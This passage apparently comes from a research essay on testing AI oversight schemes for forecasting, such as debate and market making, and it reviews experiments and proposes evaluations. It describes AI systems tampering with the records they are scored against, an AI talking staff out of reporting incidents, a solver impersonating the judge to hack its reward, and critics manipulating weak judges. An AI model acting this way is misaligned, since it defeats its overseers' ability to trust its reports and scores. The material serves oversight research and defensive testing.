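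Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence suggests that AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. An overseer could therefore limit how much an AI writes to the judge, but this would also exclude honest arguments that need many steps.

The judge also shouldn't see the forecast before stating a belief, since a trusting judge may adopt the forecast. If the developer instead scores the AI against an observed outcome, persuading the judge doesn't improve the AI's score unless the judge controls the decision or settles the question.

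### Tampering with the record

The person who decides what the outcome was may have a stake in the answer, as can happen in human prediction markets. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a market on a peace deal with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and in June traders were disputing whether an interim agreement met that condition. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote to settle Polymarket disputes, and a voter who has also bet on the market has a financial reason to favour one reading of "permanent".

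An AI could influence a record more directly. In the earlier example, an overseer asks whether the company's log will record an incident within 90 days. For Plan A, the honest forecast was 6.9%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.064. An AI that can edit the log can reduce that loss to zero by forecasting 0% and deleting any entry, or by forecasting 100% and adding one. It could also talk staff out of reporting what they noticed. In 2026 there were several documented cases of AI agents interfering with their own grading, so developers have to plan for this.

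The basic precautions are to keep the forecasting AI away from the records and the scoring code, and to store an unalterable copy of each question and forecast. Whoever looks up the answer shouldn't know what the AI predicted. For important questions, the developer can require two independent sources, such as the company's log and an outside audit. These precautions don't stop the AI from changing the event it is predicting.

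### Which resolution is open to which attack

The forms of resolution have different weaknesses.

| Forecast scored against | Changing the event | Changing the decision | Influencing whoever settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's final belief | Helps only if the judge learns of the change | Little to gain, since the judge states a belief either way | The main weakness, because persuading the judge changes the score |
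| An observed outcome | Possible if people read the forecast first | Possible if the decision determines what anyone observes | Possible through vague wording or access to the record |
| Another forecaster's report | Helps only if the other forecaster expects or sees the change | Little to gain, since the report arrives either way | Possible if copies collude or one participant manipulates the final price |

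An overseer who scores forecasts against outcomes can prevent the first two attacks by hiding a random sample of the forecasts and scoring only those. This works only for decisions the overseer is willing to make without the AI's advice.

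## Testing a scheme before relying on it

Researchers have hardly tested market making. Holmes's 2024 demonstration, a project for a course on AI alignment, left out the training steps, and Holmes described it as a toy that falls short of evaluating the proposal.

### Market making with no judge to predict

*From Competition to Coordination* describes a larger experiment with two copies of the same model. One copy, the market maker, reads a yes-or-no question, makes a claim, gives its reasons and states a number between 0 and 1. The other copy, the trader, writes a one-sentence argument meant to move that number as far as possible, and the market maker answers again. A run ends after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three numbers lie within 0.2 of each other.

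The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgments for 16 models on five sets of questions. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
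| Everyday morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but its figures for the five models average −0.3. Some of the averages also depend heavily on one model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 17 points on common misconceptions, while the other three Llamas gained about 1 point on average. The two open GPT models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, lost accuracy in eight of their ten results.

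The researchers suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones are already accurate or too confident to change their answers. The Qwen results on justice fit this. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters gained 18 to 20 points, while the smallest and largest gained about 1 point or less. On everyday dilemmas, however, the largest Qwen model gained the most.

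The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it gives no table of debate results. Its conclusion says that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point. This is too little evidence to rank the two methods.

A more basic difference from Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* is that the experiment's market maker states its own opinion instead of predicting a separate judge's. The experiment therefore measures whether a model improves its answer after reading objections from a copy of itself. The experiment trained neither copy, so it can't show whether a market maker would learn to anticipate arguments or an adversary would learn to mislead.

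The comparison also favours the longer procedure. A full run uses ten judgments and nine arguments, while the baseline is a single judgment. Averaging 19 independent answers from the same model would be a fairer baseline. The stopping rule is also loose, because the sequence 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 counts as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes and the value is still rising.

The prompt told the trader not to make up information, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test deceptive traders. They also report only accuracy, so the results don't show how good the final numbers were as probabilities.

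### People predicting a researcher

A trial with human forecasters did have a separate judge. In *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the organisers asked people to predict what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the accuracy of books, would conclude about claims from a history of European industrialisation. One claim was that Britain's laws before industrialisation had favoured it more than those of continental Europe. The trial had three stages:

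1. Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate.
2. The forecasters predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research, and explained their reasoning in comments. Their pay depended on how far they improved on the group's combined forecast.
3. She picked claims at random and researched eight of them in six hours.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would pick, so they had reason to take all of them seriously. The organisers could therefore add claims without using more of her time, but they would have to raise the total prize money in proportion.

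The combined forecast of 19 people recruited through forecasting circles had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, which the organisers compare to giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's first estimates scored about −4, roughly like giving 5% to something that happens. A second group, recruited from an online paid-task platform, did about as badly as Van Nostrand's estimates, but it had also put in less effort.

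Having 19 forecasters predict Van Nostrand's answers cost 20% more per question than asking her directly. According to the companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, they provided about 73% as much information per unit of cost as she did. But most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts, so a smaller group might have been worth the cost.

The trial supports the idea that people can predict a careful judge, but it involved only eight claims and one judge. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments, with their opinions and probabilities removed, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have supplied some of the evidence that made their predictions come true. She was consistent when she rechecked her work, but the organisers had no independent record of which claims were true.

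They suggest asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judge. Someone who predicts the judge well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. A developer can ask an AI for both numbers too. In the drug example, the AI would give its own estimate of 20% and predict that the judge will end at 50%. The gap would show how much of the AI's knowledge the arguments had failed to convey. The developer would still have to reward the AI's own estimate in some way that doesn't depend on the judge.

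### Debate experiments in 2026

Researchers have much more evidence about debate than about schemes that score predictions, and some of the ways debate failed could also affect those schemes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model recognise correct answers. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

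The judge's accuracy was measured with an F1 score, which a judge can't raise much by always giving the same verdict. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the defence, although the gain for one of these pairs fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The other two pairs showed no clear change, and their judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it.

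A single critique gave almost all the benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from the same team, adds mathematics problems and reports that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

#### Training against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate training on competition mathematics reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The difference in behaviour was larger. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete.

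The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, but this required a limit on the length of critiques, which the team set at between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct.

A July 2026 post, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, reports a mixed result from a similar experiment. Proposed solutions became more accurate throughout training, and with a weak judge their accuracy rose further than without a critic. In the longer form of debate, however, the judge started rejecting many correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

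The post reports one run per condition, and more work went into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Even so, someone who measured only the solutions would have concluded that training was going well, while a developer who relied on the judge's verdicts would have been misled more and more often.

#### Human judges and AI judges

An experiment with AI judges may not predict what happens with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, the share did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

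AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. The human result also shows why a tester should record what judges believe beforehand. The human judges' score of 57.6% on a choice between two statements was an improvement only because Carro and colleagues had chosen the statements so that about half of the judges would start out wrong. Without that information, the score looks little better than guessing.

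### Choosing the questions

A fair test of these schemes needs questions that the tester can answer but the judge can't. The tester keeps the answers hidden from the judge and from every model, except where a scheme needs outcomes for training, and those outcomes come from separate questions. Three sets of questions would test different claims:

- *Arguable questions* have an answer that a model can defend step by step, such as competition mathematics or a bug in a program.
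- *Pattern-based questions* depend on something the model has learned from data and can't explain.
- *Future questions* resolve over the next few months, so nobody can leak the answers.

The pattern-based set is the hardest to build, because the tester has to be sure both that the model has learned the pattern and that it can't argue for it. The tester can invent the data, using a hidden formula that gives each imaginary drug a chance of passing based on a dozen features. The formula is used to generate thousands of records of drugs that passed or failed. A model trained on these records can learn the pattern without storing the individual cases, and the tester knows the exact probability that each new drug will pass.

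The tester then asks the trained model to persuade the judge about some of the new drugs. If the judge's forecasts improve, the model can explain at least part of the pattern, and the tester needs a more complicated formula. For the main test, half of the new drugs could have a 20% chance and half an 80% chance, so a judge who hasn't seen the records should stay at 50%.

Outcome scoring needs another check, because overseers want to use it on questions whose outcomes they will never see. The tester can teach the model invented records on two subjects, such as drugs and shipping delays. The developer then scores the model's forecasts only on shipping delays, and the tester checks whether the model also reports what it knows about drugs.

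Questions about future events guard against mistakes in the invented data. AI systems already forecast public events about as well as professional forecasters, so the tester uses these questions to test whether a scheme gets a model to report its best forecast. Checking calibration usually takes hundreds of such questions.

### Running the comparison

The test should include training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that theoretical work on oversight has mostly assumed that a model will learn the right answers, without examining how training would get it there. The tester trains a separate copy of the same model under each scheme, and someone else checks each copy against the hidden answers at regular intervals. Nobody should use those checks to decide when to stop training, because a developer without the answers couldn't do that.

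#### Equal computation

Every scheme should get the same amount of computation, counting the judge and any adversary as well as the model the developer will deploy. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* sampled many solutions and critiques without training any model, and picked the ones that did best with the judge. As a control, it let the solver think for as many extra words as the debate would have used. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on formal mathematical proofs.

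Another baseline is a single good judge. *SLMJury* (2026) compared individual judges with panels and found that the best judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best panel of three cost three times as much and reached only 89.61%, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. The researchers also tested debates between judges, and none did better than its strongest participant alone.

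The tester should also train one copy of the model directly on the correct answers. Its performance gives a ceiling, as in the two debate-training experiments. If this copy learns to forecast 20% for a drug and the market maker forecasts 50%, the knowledge was available and the scheme failed to bring it out.

#### A planted manipulator

The tester repeats each comparison with a participant who tries to make the result wrong. In debate and market making, this could be an adversary that knows the hidden answer and is rewarded when the judge ends up further from that answer. In one useful test, the adversary gets both the misleading claim and its correction from the example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, and can leave out the correction. The tester then counts how often the judge ends near 40% instead of 20%.

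Testing other schemes requires different kinds of manipulator. For a self-resolving market, the tester could have one in ten reporters always report 90%. For outcome scoring, the tester could let the forecaster edit a copy of the log used to settle some of the questions, and see whether it does.

A tester who instructs a model to mislead also has to either stop training it or reward it for causing errors. Otherwise, training can override the instruction. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but it was rewarded for convincing the judge and soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

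### What to measure

A judge can be accurate under a scheme that provides no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method, OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Today's models usually answer honestly, so the judge would usually be right, but the judge would believe a dishonest model just as readily.

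One proposed test measures how much higher a model scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 80% when a model defends it, and the wrong answer 60% when a model defends that instead, the difference is ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single AI did worse than ignoring the AI's arguments and rewarding it for agreeing with the judge's initial opinion.

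A tester can calculate a similar difference for stated probabilities. In the drug example, the correct 20% scores worse than 50% when scored against the judge's belief, but better when scored against the trial result. This calculation is an easy first test because it requires no model training. A scheme that penalises the correct probability is unlikely to teach a model to report it.

After training, the tester compares each forecast with the answer and with the probability the judge gave before any discussion. On the invented drugs, a judge who always says 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who reports the correct probabilities has an expected loss of 0.16, so the largest expected gain over the judge's prior is 0.09. With 500 drugs, luck would typically shift the measured gain by about 0.01. The tester can remove this noise by comparing forecasts with the known probabilities instead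 of the simulated results.

A market maker that predicts 50% every time would be well calibrated, because half of the drugs pass. The tester therefore also needs to measure how much the forecasts improve on the prior.

### Results that would count against each scheme

| Scheme | Result that would count against it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Its answers to arguable questions are no better than those of the same model with more time to think | Debaters win more often while accuracy falls, or the judge rejects more correct answers |
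| Market making | Its forecasts on arguable questions are no better than the judge's prior | The market maker predicts the judge more accurately without getting closer to the hidden answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover earns as much for false claims as for true ones | The estimator's probabilities contradict one another, and the prover profits from this when its claim is false |
| Outcome scoring | The model doesn't report what it knows about subjects that weren't scored | Forecasts are good for shipping delays but stay near 50% for drugs |
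| Self-resolving markets and peer prediction | Reporters agree with one another but not with the answers | Disagreement shrinks while the Brier loss doesn't, or one manipulator moves the final forecast |

Market making should gain almost nothing on the pattern-based questions, because the judge has no argument to respond to. That result would confirm the theory. If the gain were large, the tester would first check whether the adversary had found a way to explain the pattern. If it hadn't, the judge may have learned to trust the model's unsupported statements, and the tester should find out whether a manipulator can exploit that trust.

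A failed result for outcome scoring can also be misread. If the model predicts 50% for every drug, it may be withholding the pattern it learned, or it may never have learned it. The copy trained on the correct answers helps to tell which. If that copy also stays near 50%, the tester should fix the records or use a stronger model before concluding that the scheme is at fault.

The planted manipulator is limited by the tester's ideas about manipulation. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that such tests depend on whether current models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. A scheme that resists an adversary that withholds corrections may still fail against a stronger model that finds a different trick, so a developer would have to repeat the test with each new model.
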